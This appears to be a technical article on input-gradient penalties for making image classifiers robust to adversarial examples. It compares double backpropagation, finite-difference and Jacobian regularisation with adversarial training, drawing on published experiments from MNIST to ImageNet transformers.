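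Experimenters can also keep the image size fixed and vary the number of directions in which the attacker can perturb the image. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) does this by confining perturbations to a chosen subspace of the 150,528-dimensional input space.

### A small gradient can reflect overconfidence

The derivation supports penalising the gradient only if a smaller gradient means that adversarial examples are further away. The two-pixel classifier shows how this can fail. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the loss and its gradient:

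| Weights | Margin | Loss | L1 norm of the loss gradient | L1 norm of the margin gradient | L∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.180 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (30, −10) | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000008 | 40 | 0.5 |

Making the weights ten times larger reduces the loss gradient to about 8 × 10⁻⁸ but doesn't make the input harder to attack. An L∞ change of size s lowers the margin by s times the L1 norm of the weights, so the distance to the decision boundary is 0.5 for both the original weights (2/4) and the larger ones (20/40). At a budget of 0.6, the first-order rule predicts that the loss for the larger weights will rise by about 5 × 10⁻⁸, but it actually rises to 4.0 and the model misclassifies the input.

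The gradient almost vanishes because the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of only 2 × 10⁻⁹, and that probability multiplies the weights in the gradient. A small loss gradient can therefore reflect overconfidence, but it can also reflect too little confidence, as in the first row, where the weights are so small that the output hardly changes with the input.

Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the effect of overconfidence in another defence, defensive distillation, which divides a network's logits by a constant (50 in their tests) during training but not afterwards. Removing the division makes the logits 50 times larger. On two of the three datasets, the gradients then rounded to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. Perturbations computed on other networks still fooled the distilled network.

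Larger weights do not lower the gradient penalty on every image. If the two-pixel classifier gets an image wrong by a margin of −2, the L1 norm of the loss gradient is 3.5, and multiplying the weights by ten raises it to 40. Misclassified training images therefore limit how large the weights grow. But a large network may classify nearly all its training images correctly, and then little prevents training from lowering the penalty by making the network more confident.

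The gradient can also be small on the training images without being small elsewhere. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. They suggest that a network's gradients away from its training points may drift back towards what they were at the start of training. A defender should therefore measure gradients on images the network has not seen, and check the distance to the decision boundary.

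### How the computation runs

A training step with double backpropagation goes as follows:

1. Run the image forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels to get the input gradient g. The program keeps a record of this calculation so that it can differentiate it later.
3. Compute the penalty, such as λ‖g‖₂², and add it to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights. For the penalty, this means going back through the calculation in step 2 and then through the forward run in step 1.
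5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the total.

Step 4 depends on how each entry of the input gradient changes with each weight. For a network with ten million weights and CIFAR-10 images, a full table of these second derivatives would have about 30 billion entries. The derivative of ‖g‖₂² is twice the table multiplied by g, and automatic differentiation can compute that product without building the table. *Chainer* (2019), which describes a deep-learning framework, equates this with the standard calculation of a Hessian-vector product, the second-derivative matrix times a vector. This calculation works only if the framework builds its backward pass from operations that it can also differentiate.

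Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, measures computation by counting linear operations, the matrix multiplications or convolutions between layers that take up most of the time. In a network with L layers, ordinary training uses L of them in the forward pass and L − 1 in the backward pass, because it doesn't need the derivative with respect to the pixels. Double backpropagation behaves like training a network twice as deep and uses 4L − 1. With 20 layers, that is 79 operations instead of 39, or about twice the work.

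Within a small region around an image, a ReLU network's logits are exactly linear in the pixels, and their slopes stay constant until some neuron switches on or off. Etmann shows that these slopes depend on the weights even within a region, so training can reduce the penalty. The penalty jumps when a weight change moves an image into another region, but averaging over a batch of images smooths out the jumps.

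A penalty at the training image controls the slope only in that image's own region. A small change to the image may be enough for an attacker to reach a neighbouring region where the loss is much steeper. Penalties on curvature address this problem.

### Replacing the second differentiation with a small step

Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks and estimated the gradient's size from two values of the loss. If u is the direction of the gradient, scaled to an L2 length of 1, then

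‖g‖₂² ≈ [ (J(x + hu) − J(x)) / h ]²

The experiments use a step h of 0.01. Each training iteration first computes g by ordinary backpropagation and scales it to get u. The program then treats u as a constant, so it never differentiates through the calculation of g. It computes the loss at x and at x + hu, forms the penalty from the difference, and backpropagates once to the weights. Fixing u introduces no error to first order, because u is the direction of steepest increase and a slight change in direction would barely change the slope.

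For the two-pixel classifier with weights (3, −1), the true L2 norm of the gradient is 0.377. A step of 0.01 raises the loss from 0.12693 to 0.13075, and dividing the difference by 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.382. The estimate is slightly too high because the loss curves upwards. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful because penalising the estimate also penalises the curvature.

An L1 version, for L∞ attackers, uses u = sign(g)/√d. The dot product of g and sign(g) is the L1 norm of g, so the squared difference estimates ‖g‖₁²/d. Finlay and Oberman describe the result as the squared L1 norm, without the division by d. On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so reusing their λ with an exactly computed squared L1 norm would make the penalty 3,072 times too strong.

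The finite-difference method closely resembles one-step adversarial training. Both methods compute the loss on a clean image and on a copy moved along the signs of the gradient. The finite-difference method squares the difference between the two losses. On CIFAR-10, it moves each pixel value by 0.00018, about 170 times less than a budget of 8/255.

Finlay and Oberman found that finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. Training a CIFAR-10 network took about 5.2 hours with the penalty and 2.1 without, compared with 10.8 to 12.1 hours for adversarial training with seven attack steps. On ImageNet, the penalty raised the training time from 20 hours to about 33 on four graphics processors. Finlay and Oberman describe this as a 50% increase, but it is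 between 61% and 67% based on the times they report.

### A robustness bound for each image

A measured gradient can also be used to estimate an image's distance from its nearest adversarial example. Finlay and Oberman start with a loss threshold ℓ₀ below which the model is always correct. For cross-entropy, ℓ₀ can be ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because a lower loss means that the correct class has a probability above one half. To cause a misclassification, an attacker has to raise the loss from J(x) to at least ℓ₀.

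Their simpler bound uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which is the steepest slope the loss has anywhere. Raising the loss by ℓ₀ − J(x) then takes a perturbation of at least

‖r‖ ≥ (ℓ₀ − J(x)) / L

In the two-pixel example, the L1 norm of the gradient never exceeds L = 4, so the bound is (0.693 − 0.127)/4 = 0.14. This is valid but well below the true distance of 0.5. With weights ten times larger, L is 40 and the bound falls to 0.017, even though the true distance is unchanged.

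Their tighter bound uses the slope at the image itself, so it needs a correction for how far the loss departs from a straight line. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its first-order prediction, over all images and all perturbations up to size ε. No adversarial example exists within ε of x if

(ℓ₀ − J(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖_q ≥ ε

Without the correction, the calculated safe distance for the two-pixel classifier with weights (3, −1) would be (0.693 − 0.127)/0.477 = 1.19, more than twice the true distance. With the larger weights, it would be about eight million.

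A different loss can reduce the problem. Finlay and Oberman adapt one from Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class. It is negative when the prediction is correct, so ℓ₀ is 0. In the two-pixel example, the equivalent loss is minus the margin, which is exactly linear in the pixels, so ω is 0. The bound is then 2/4 = 0.5 for the original weights and 20/40 = 0.5 for the larger ones, both equal to the true distance.

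The bound shows why a small gradient is not sufficient, since the gap ℓ₀ − J(x) must also be large and the correction small. Ordinary training widens the gap, while the penalty reduces the gradient. If the network reduces its gradient by making all its probabilities more alike, the gap also shrinks and the image may be no safer.

The guarantee holds only if L and ω(ε) are true upper limits, but nobody can calculate them exactly for a realistic network. Finlay and Oberman estimate them by fitting an extreme value distribution to the largest values found in batches of images. They acknowledge that the result is a heuristic and fails on some test images. For one CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ budget of 8/255, the bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3%, but their attacks produced 58.7%. The simpler bound was valid in principle but useless in that test, because it allowed an error rate of 100%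 at every distance.

### Which derivatives to penalise

The loss gradient combines the gradients of the logits. If pₖ is the probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

∇ₓJ = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · ∇ₓzₖ

When the network is confident and correct, every factor pₖ − yₖ is close to zero. With logits of 10, 6 and 2, the factors are about −0.018, 0.018 and 0.0003, so each logit's gradient is scaled to less than 2% of its size in the loss gradient. Penalising the logit gradients directly removes this dependence on confidence.

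Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, do this with the input Jacobian of the logits, D, which has one row per class and one column per pixel value. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖D‖_F² = Σₖ ‖∇ₓzₖ‖₂²

To justify the penalty, they approximate the L2 distance to the boundary with another class. That distance is roughly the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, and this length is at most √2 · ‖D‖_F. So, to first order, the smallest perturbation that fools the network satisfies

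‖r‖₂ ≥ (smallest gap between the correct logit and another) / (√2 · ‖D‖_F)

In the two-pixel example, if one logit is w·x and the other is 0, the gap between them is 2, ‖D‖_F is 3.16 and the bound is 0.447. The true L2 distance is 0.632. The bound does not account for curvature, so on a real network it is only approximate and may not hold.

The Jacobian penalty has the opposite weakness to the loss-gradient penalty, because shrinking the weights reduces it. Multiplying or dividing the weights by ten changes ‖D‖_F by the same factor but leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged. The cross-entropy term limits this shrinkage, because smaller weights also reduce the margin and raise the loss, from 0.127 to 0.598 in the example. For a purely linear model, the Jacobian contains only the weights, so the squared penalty is ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights.

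Adding the same function of the pixels to every logit changes the Jacobian but not the prediction, which depends only on differences between logits. Such an addition doesn't affect the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko, which penalises ‖∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓzⱼ‖₂² for pairs of classes. Jakubovitz and Giryes object to the number of terms, since 100 classes give 4,950 pairs but only 100 logit gradients.

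The exact penalty needs a separate gradient for each logit, although Jakubovitz and Giryes describe the overhead as one extra backpropagation step. Even 100 gradients take a lot of computation. By Etmann's count, a 20-layer network with 10 classes needs 629 linear operations per step with the penalty and 39 without it. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the penalty raises the count to about 59,000. Etmann gives a shortcut for ReLU networks that combines part of the work across classes, but it saves only about a third of the operations.

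Random projection makes the cost nearly independent of the number of classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, draw a random list v of C numbers, one per class, and scale it to length 1. They combine the logits into the single number v·z and compute the gradient of that number. The average over all possible draws gives the exact norm:

‖D‖_F² = C · average of ‖∇ₓ(v·z)‖₂²

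The formula works because each squared entry of v averages 1/C, while the products of different entries average zero. One draw per image gives a rough estimate, but the errors largely cancel across a batch, leaving a typical error of roughly 10% with 100 images. On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference between this estimate and the exact penalty, and training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. The largest increase they saw was about twofold, on CIFAR-10. Their training algorithm includes the factor C, but one of their printed formulas omits it, so code based on that formula would apply a penalty C times too weak.

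*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used random projection to improve accuracy on clean images, and reported no loss compared with the full calculation. It also found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits worked somewhat better than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities.

*Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents J-SIGR, a method that penalises the loss gradient only at pixels that matter little to the prediction. To find these pixels, J-SIGR adds random noise to an image, computes the derivatives of the classifier's outputs with respect to the noisy image's pixels, and passes them through a small extra layer trained to make the result resemble the original image. This produces a saliency map, which scores how much each pixel matters, and the penalty applies only where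 the score is at or below a threshold. The network can stay sensitive to the object in the picture while becoming less sensitive to the background.

That selection alone would leave the important pixels unprotected, and an L∞ attacker can change those too. J-SIGR also penalises the full Jacobian, which covers every pixel, so any benefit from the selection has to be measured against training with the Jacobian penalty alone.

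The table compares the methods for an image with d pixel values and C classes.

| Method | What it penalises | Gradients needed for the penalty | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Doshi-Velez | ‖∇ₓJ‖₂² | 1 | Chosen on validation images |
| Finlay and Oberman | Estimate of ‖∇ₓJ‖₂² or ‖∇ₓJ‖₁²/d | 1, with no second differentiation | 0.1 or 1 |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes | Square root of ‖D‖_F² summed over images | C | 0.1 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 |
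| Hoffman and colleagues | Estimate of ‖D‖_F² | 1 per random draw | 0.01 on MNIST |
| J-SIGR | ‖∇ₓJ‖₂² at low-saliency pixels, plus ‖D‖_F² | 1 for the loss, plus those for the Jacobian | 0.5 for each penalty |

### Choosing the penalty weight

The values of λ in the table are not comparable, because some methods square the norm and others do not, and Hoffman and colleagues halve their penalty before adding it. A suitable λ also depends on the pixel scale. Rescaling pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 makes every derivative 255 times smaller and a squared penalty about 65,000 times smaller, so the same λ would have almost no effect.

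The penalty weight λ corresponds directly to the attack budget ε only when the penalty is the unsquared norm of the loss gradient. Setting λ = ε then makes the penalised loss equal to the first-order estimate of the loss under attack, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 suggests a weight of about 0.031 on the L1 norm. For the other penalties, researchers choose the weight by training networks with several values and comparing them.

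Among networks that kept at least 97% of the normal accuracy on validation images, Ross and Doshi-Velez picked the penalty weight λ with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples transferred from other networks. Hoffman and colleagues balanced clean accuracy against accuracy under random noise. Jakubovitz and Giryes looked for a good balance between the cross-entropy and the penalty, and J-SIGR gives its two penalties equal weight. None of these rules uses a strong adaptive attack, so the chosen weight may not be the best against one.

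If the gradient penalty is weighted too heavily, the network's output stops depending on the image. In the extreme case, the network gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10% for every image. Its input gradient is zero and no attack can change its output, but its accuracy is 10%.

Error on clean images starts to rise well before that point. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, it was 4.4% without a penalty. The L1 penalty raised it to 6.5% at λ = 0.1 and 9.0% at λ = 1, and the L2 penalty raised it to 8.0% and 20.3%. On ImageNet, where they counted a prediction as wrong only if the correct class was not among the top five, the L2 penalty raised the error from 6.9% to 7.7% and then 10.3%. The same λ therefore increased the error by very different amounts depending on the norm and the dataset.

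Jakubovitz and Giryes first train a network normally, then continue training with the penalty. This can slightly reduce the loss of clean accuracy, and it lets them apply the penalty to existing networks. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 98.44% with this approach and 98.35% with the penalty in place from the start, compared with 99.08% for the undefended network.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as regularisation gets stronger, accuracy on ordinary inputs holds up at first, then falls rapidly. When this fall began, many of the remaining adversarial examples still contained changes that people could not see. On the networks they tested, a stronger penalty could not remove those examples without a large loss of accuracy.

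## How well gradient-penalised networks resist attack

The first gradient-penalised networks resisted some attacks, but either the attacks were weak by later standards or the networks were much less robust than adversarially trained ones. In 2024, a penalised network came within five percentage points of multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The older scores are not directly comparable with the newer ones because researchers tested the older networks against earlier attacks.

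### Examples transferred between small networks

In 2017 Ross and Doshi-Velez tested a small convolutional network on three simple image datasets: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They trained four versions of the network, one normally, one with defensive distillation, one with one-step adversarial training at ε = 0.3, and one with the gradient penalty. Then they made FGSM examples from each version and tested them on all the others.

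The penalised networks held up well against adversarial examples made for the other versions. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in its training, and the penalty generally did better above that. But white-box FGSM still fooled the penalised networks, and the examples it produced fooled every other version equally well. On SVHN, they fooled even a network trained with both defences. An attacker who cannot see the target could therefore train a penalised substitute and use examples made for it against the target.

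The white-box attack beat the transferred ones, as it should, so these results don't suggest gradient masking. But the defence failed against an attacker with full knowledge, even one who took only a single step. Ross and Doshi-Velez don't report accuracy under PGD. They ran iterated attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong class, but considered accuracy misleading there because many altered images looked more like the chosen class than the original one.

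Eleven people each looked at 30 altered digits and named the most plausible and second most plausible reading of each. On MNIST, they chose the attacker's target as the most plausible digit for 16.4% of the images made from the gradient-penalised network, 2.0% of those from the undefended network and none of those from the distilled network. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. If a person also reads an altered digit as the attacker's target, the attacker has changed what the picture shows, and the network has hardly made a mistake.

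The study was a small pilot. Ross and Doshi-Velez also counted a network's mistake as reasonable if people found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit. By that measure, the penalised network made more reasonable mistakes than the undefended one, but the p-values of 0.07 and 0.08 were just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They did not include an adversarially trained network, so the study cannot show that the penalty has an advantage over adversarial training.

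### The Jacobian penalty and DeepFool

In 2018 Jakubovitz and Giryes measured how much an attacker has to change an image to fool the network. Their main attack, DeepFool, treats the decision boundaries as flat, moves the image towards the nearest one, and repeats until the network's prediction changes. For each image, they divided the L2 length of the change by the L2 length of the image, then reported the average as a percentage.

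| Defence | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, average change | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
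| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the perturbation DeepFool needed to cause a misclassification, and adding adversarial training raised it to five times that of the undefended network. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. The Jacobian penalty also gave the highest accuracy under FGSM. Under an attack that changes a few influential pixels, it did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest this is because their penalty controls L2 changes, while the attack limits the number of altered pixels.

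DeepFool is an iterated white-box attack that uses the gradients of the logits, so a vanishing loss gradient in an overconfident network does not stop it. However, the first boundary it crosses may not be the nearest. If the penalty makes the boundaries harder to approximate with flat surfaces, DeepFool will overestimate the distance to the nearest one. The main experiments do not include PGD or a gradient-free attack that could check for this.

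The adversarial training in the table is also a weak baseline. It raised the average change on CIFAR-10 only from 1.21% to 1.23%, whereas multi-step adversarial training made the average L2 distance about six times larger in Finlay and Oberman's experiments a year later. The two experiments used different networks and attacks, but the difference is large enough to make the Jacobian penalty's advantage over adversarial training unconvincing.

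### A comparison with multi-step adversarial training

In 2019, Finlay and Oberman compared gradient-penalised networks with a stronger baseline, adversarial training with seven attack steps. They trained ResNeXt-34 networks with ReLU on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 random test images in four ways: PGD; the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small successful perturbation; the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients; and LogBarrier, which does not rely on the local slope at the clean image. For each image they kept whichever result was closest to the original. The accuracies below are 100% minus the errors they report.

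| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust at L∞ 2/255 | Robust at L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% |

At 2/255, the network with the stronger penalty came within 1.7 points of the best adversarially trained network, a gap that could be chance with 1,000 images. At 8/255, it was 12.7 points behind. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% better, but at 8/255 that matches only the gap to the network adversarially trained for the smaller budget. The penalised network kept seven points more clean accuracy than the network adversarially trained at 8/255 and took less than half as long to train.

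Under L2 attacks, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81 with the stronger L2 penalty, 0.74 with adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.12 with no defence. This comparison may favour the penalty, because the adversarially trained networks were trained to resist L∞ attacks. The penalised network also misclassified 20.3% of clean images.

Finlay and Oberman trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet in runs of 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors. With the stronger penalty, top-five accuracy was 47.2% at an L∞ budget of 2/255, compared with 9.8% for the undefended network. At 8/255, the penalised network's accuracy fell to 4.1%. They lacked the computing resources for multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, so the experiment shows that the penalty can be used at that scale, but not whether it is competitive with adversarial training.

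Their choice of attacks was a serious attempt to detect masking. PGD found the nearest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other attacks found a closer one for a significant share, so PGD alone would have overstated robustness. They also used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's prediction with a vote over many noisy copies of the image. A decisive enough vote guarantees that no L2 perturbation below a certain size can change the outcome. At a size of 0.25, the guaranteed accuracy was 53% for the penalised network and 10%, no better than guessing, for the undefended one. Networks trained specifically for smoothing reached 60% and 74%.

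Masked gradients cannot inflate that guarantee, because it does not depend on an attack. However, it protects only the vote, not the original network. The 41.3% at 8/255 may be too high, because the attacks were a fixed set that predates AutoAttack and none was designed for this defence.

### A penalised transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the penalty on a modern architecture, the base size of the Swin Transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates the patches within small windows to each other. They took an ordinarily trained network and trained it for another 100 epochs (passes through the ImageNet training set) with an L1 penalty on the loss gradient, computed only on unaltered images. For comparison, they trained the same network with three-step PGD at 4/255, following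 the strongest published recipe of the time. They measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with L∞ budgets.

| Training on ImageNet | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, with slightly better clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy almost disappeared at smaller budgets, though a network adversarially trained for 1/255 or 2/255 might have done better. Under PGD with 100 steps, the gap grew with the budget but stayed below 10 percentage points up to 32/255.

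The penalty had a weight of 1.5ε relative to the cross-entropy, so to first order the network was trained against an attack of 6/255 rather than 4/255. An even stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

### What the saving in computation is worth

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. Adversarial training with three attack steps adds six more, for a total of eight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count a total of five for training with the gradient penalty. The measured times closely match these counts. Training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training and about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. Etmann had estimated a factor of about two by counting linear operations.

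One-step adversarial training needs even less computation, at four passes. It is also mathematically close to a gradient penalty, which makes it a natural comparison. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it with a random starting point for each attack. For 43 epochs it was only 0.8 points behind the penalty under ten-step PGD. Its robustness then collapsed, and at epoch 57 the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

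This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of one large step, so a network can learn to keep the loss low there while leaving it high in between. Penalising the slope of the loss at the clean image does not allow this, which is probably why the penalised network did not collapse.

Newer one-step methods avoid the collapse in other ways. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, a small residual network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, they score between 43.2% and 44.8%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same architecture and got 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with three-step adversarial training. The training recipes differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it makes the penalty's compute saving less impressive,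 because a defender with limited compute could also use a one-step method. At 12/255, though, one-step training with only a random start falls to 0%, while a variant called N-FGSM scores 30.3%.

The gradient penalty reached 77.74% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69.81% for adversarial training. As in Finlay and Oberman's experiments, one advantage of the penalty is that it loses less clean accuracy for the robustness it provides.

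### Checking the transformer for masked gradients

The attacks on the transformer give little sign that the penalty protects it only by making the loss gradient too small for attackers to use. They ran on the complete network with full access to its weights, and AutoAttack does not rely on the cross-entropy gradient alone.

| Attack on the penalised transformer at 4/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
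| PGD, 100 steps, following the L2 gradient direction | 65% |
| PGD, 100 steps, transferred from the adversarially trained network | 63.59% |
| PGD, 100 steps, white-box | 54% |
| AutoAttack | 51.58% |

White-box PGD is almost ten points more effective than transferred PGD, and AutoAttack is stronger than both. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success by only 0.02 points, and adding the extra attacks from its extended version raised it by 0.08. Accuracy falls smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the penalised network's accuracy by 7.1 points and the adversarially trained network's by 6.8, so the penalty did not make PGD noticeably less reliable.

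Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not design a new attack for their defence. This matters less than it would for a defence with a cleaning step or a detector, because the finished model is an ordinary transformer with no extra component to bypass. An attack designed for it might search harder away from the clean image, where training applied no penalty. AutoAttack already takes many steps through that region, but accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, and the defence's developers measured it themselves.

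### Where the remaining gap comes from

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the loss, its gradient norm and its curvature along the path of a five-step PGD attack. At the clean image, the penalised and adversarially trained transformers have almost the same gradient norm and the same curvature. All three quantities grow faster in the penalised network as the attack moves away from that image. The penalty flattens the loss around the clean images it is applied to, while adversarial training also flattens it at the points an attacker reaches.

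A further experiment supports this explanation. They trained the adversarially trained transformer for one more epoch with the penalty applied at attacked images. It scored 56.49% under AutoAttack, slightly above adversarial training alone. When they continued training the penalised network with the penalty applied at images with random noise, its score rose by only about 0.4 points, to 52.04%.

The gradient penalty may also be partly wasted on clean images that the network misclassifies. The penalised network often has a small gradient on these images, while the adversarially trained network nearly always has a large gradient on the ones it misclassifies. Misclassified images count as failures even without an attack, so flattening the loss around them cannot raise robust accuracy.

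### Smooth activation functions

The 2024 experiments used a penalty much like the older ones but got a better result, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute mostly to the activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input. Older convolutional networks generally use ReLU, while the Swin Transformer uses GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

If a weight change moves a neuron's input from −0.1 to 0.1, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the network's input gradient jumps with it. GELU's slope only rises from 0.42 to 0.58. Double backpropagation misses ReLU's jumps because it differentiates the slope, and the derivative of a constant 0 or 1 is zero. Training therefore adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty without accounting for which neurons the next update will switch on or off.

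To isolate this effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, both smooth functions. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained every version, including the original with ReLU, before applying each defence for 50 epochs. The robust accuracies are for ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
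|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU adds 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty and one point with adversarial training. Adversarial training is less sensitive to the switch because it evaluates the loss at a second point and does not differentiate a slope. The penalised ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% shows that training failed altogether, rather than producing an accurate network that was easy to attack.

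The experiment used the same penalty weight for all three activation functions, and a weaker penalty might have left the ReLU network usable. The method can work with ReLU, since Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU and gained considerable robustness. Their finite-difference method compares the loss at two points, as adversarial training does.

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) also had to account for ReLU's second derivatives. It uses a Jacobian penalty to stop classifiers from relying on misleading shortcuts in the training data. Part of the penalty depends on the second derivatives of the logits, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so it uses GELU instead. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies how sharply the activation function itself bends, as measured by its largest second derivative. This is about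 0.80 for GELU and 0.50 for SiLU. SiLU did 0.6 points better in the ResNet-50 experiment, but that difference is too small to attribute to its lower maximum second derivative.

### Other reasons the older results were weaker

The penalty changes drastically in size early in training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step size to each weight. They halved the learning rate of the adversarial-training recipe and phased in the penalty over five epochs. The choice of optimiser cannot explain all the earlier results, since Ross and Doshi-Velez had already used Adam, an adaptive optimiser.

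Scale and the choice of norm probably contributed as well. Training the transformer fully took about a week on eight data-centre graphics processors, far more computation than Finlay and Oberman used. They also trained their ImageNet networks with an L2 penalty, although the attack budget in these comparisons is L∞. At a budget of 2/255, their best network had the right class among its top five guesses for 47% of images, while the 2024 transformer's first guess was right for 66%. Controlled experiments have isolated only the effect of the activation function, and only on ResNet-50.

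### Gradients that follow the edges of an image

Robust networks have smaller gradients with a different pattern. In an ordinarily trained transformer, the gradients look like noise and tend to be larger in the flat areas of an image than along its edges. The correlation between gradient size and edge strength, both on a logarithmic scale, is about −0.45. In the penalised and adversarially trained transformers, the correlation is about +0.56, and the gradients resemble rough drawings of the image.

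Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked whether this pattern is a by-product of robustness or helps to cause it. They replaced the penalty on the gradient's size with a reward for aligning the gradient of a class's logit with a map of the image's edges. The map is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at each pixel. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which depends on the gradient's direction but not its length. They drew the class at random, with more likely classes drawn more often.

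The resulting network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The latter is about 60% of what adversarial training achieves. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that making gradients resemble the image is a direct cause of robustness. They suggest that an architecture built to depend on edges might be robust even with ordinary training.

Their failed attempts suggest that the benefit may come from gradients that vary smoothly across the image, and that edges may be just one convenient target. When they aligned the gradient of the loss with the edges, training made no progress. Aligning the absolute value of the class gradient did concentrate gradients on edges, but their sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next, and the network was not robust. In the successful version, the edge map has no negative values, so matching it also discourages those flips.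 Aligning gradients with some other smooth map would help to show whether the edges themselves matter.

The first-order damage from an attack depends on the gradient's size, so changing only the gradient's direction cannot protect a network. If edge alignment produces robustness, it must also make the gradients smaller relative to the gaps between logits, even though the training objective does not require this. This may happen because a network limited to smooth patterns can no longer add up many tiny, unrelated contributions from individual pixels.

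*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* targets smoothness more directly by penalising only the high-frequency part of the input gradient, which changes rapidly from pixel to pixel. It reports more than double the robustness under PGD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robustness could still be low if the baseline was low, and PGD alone is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

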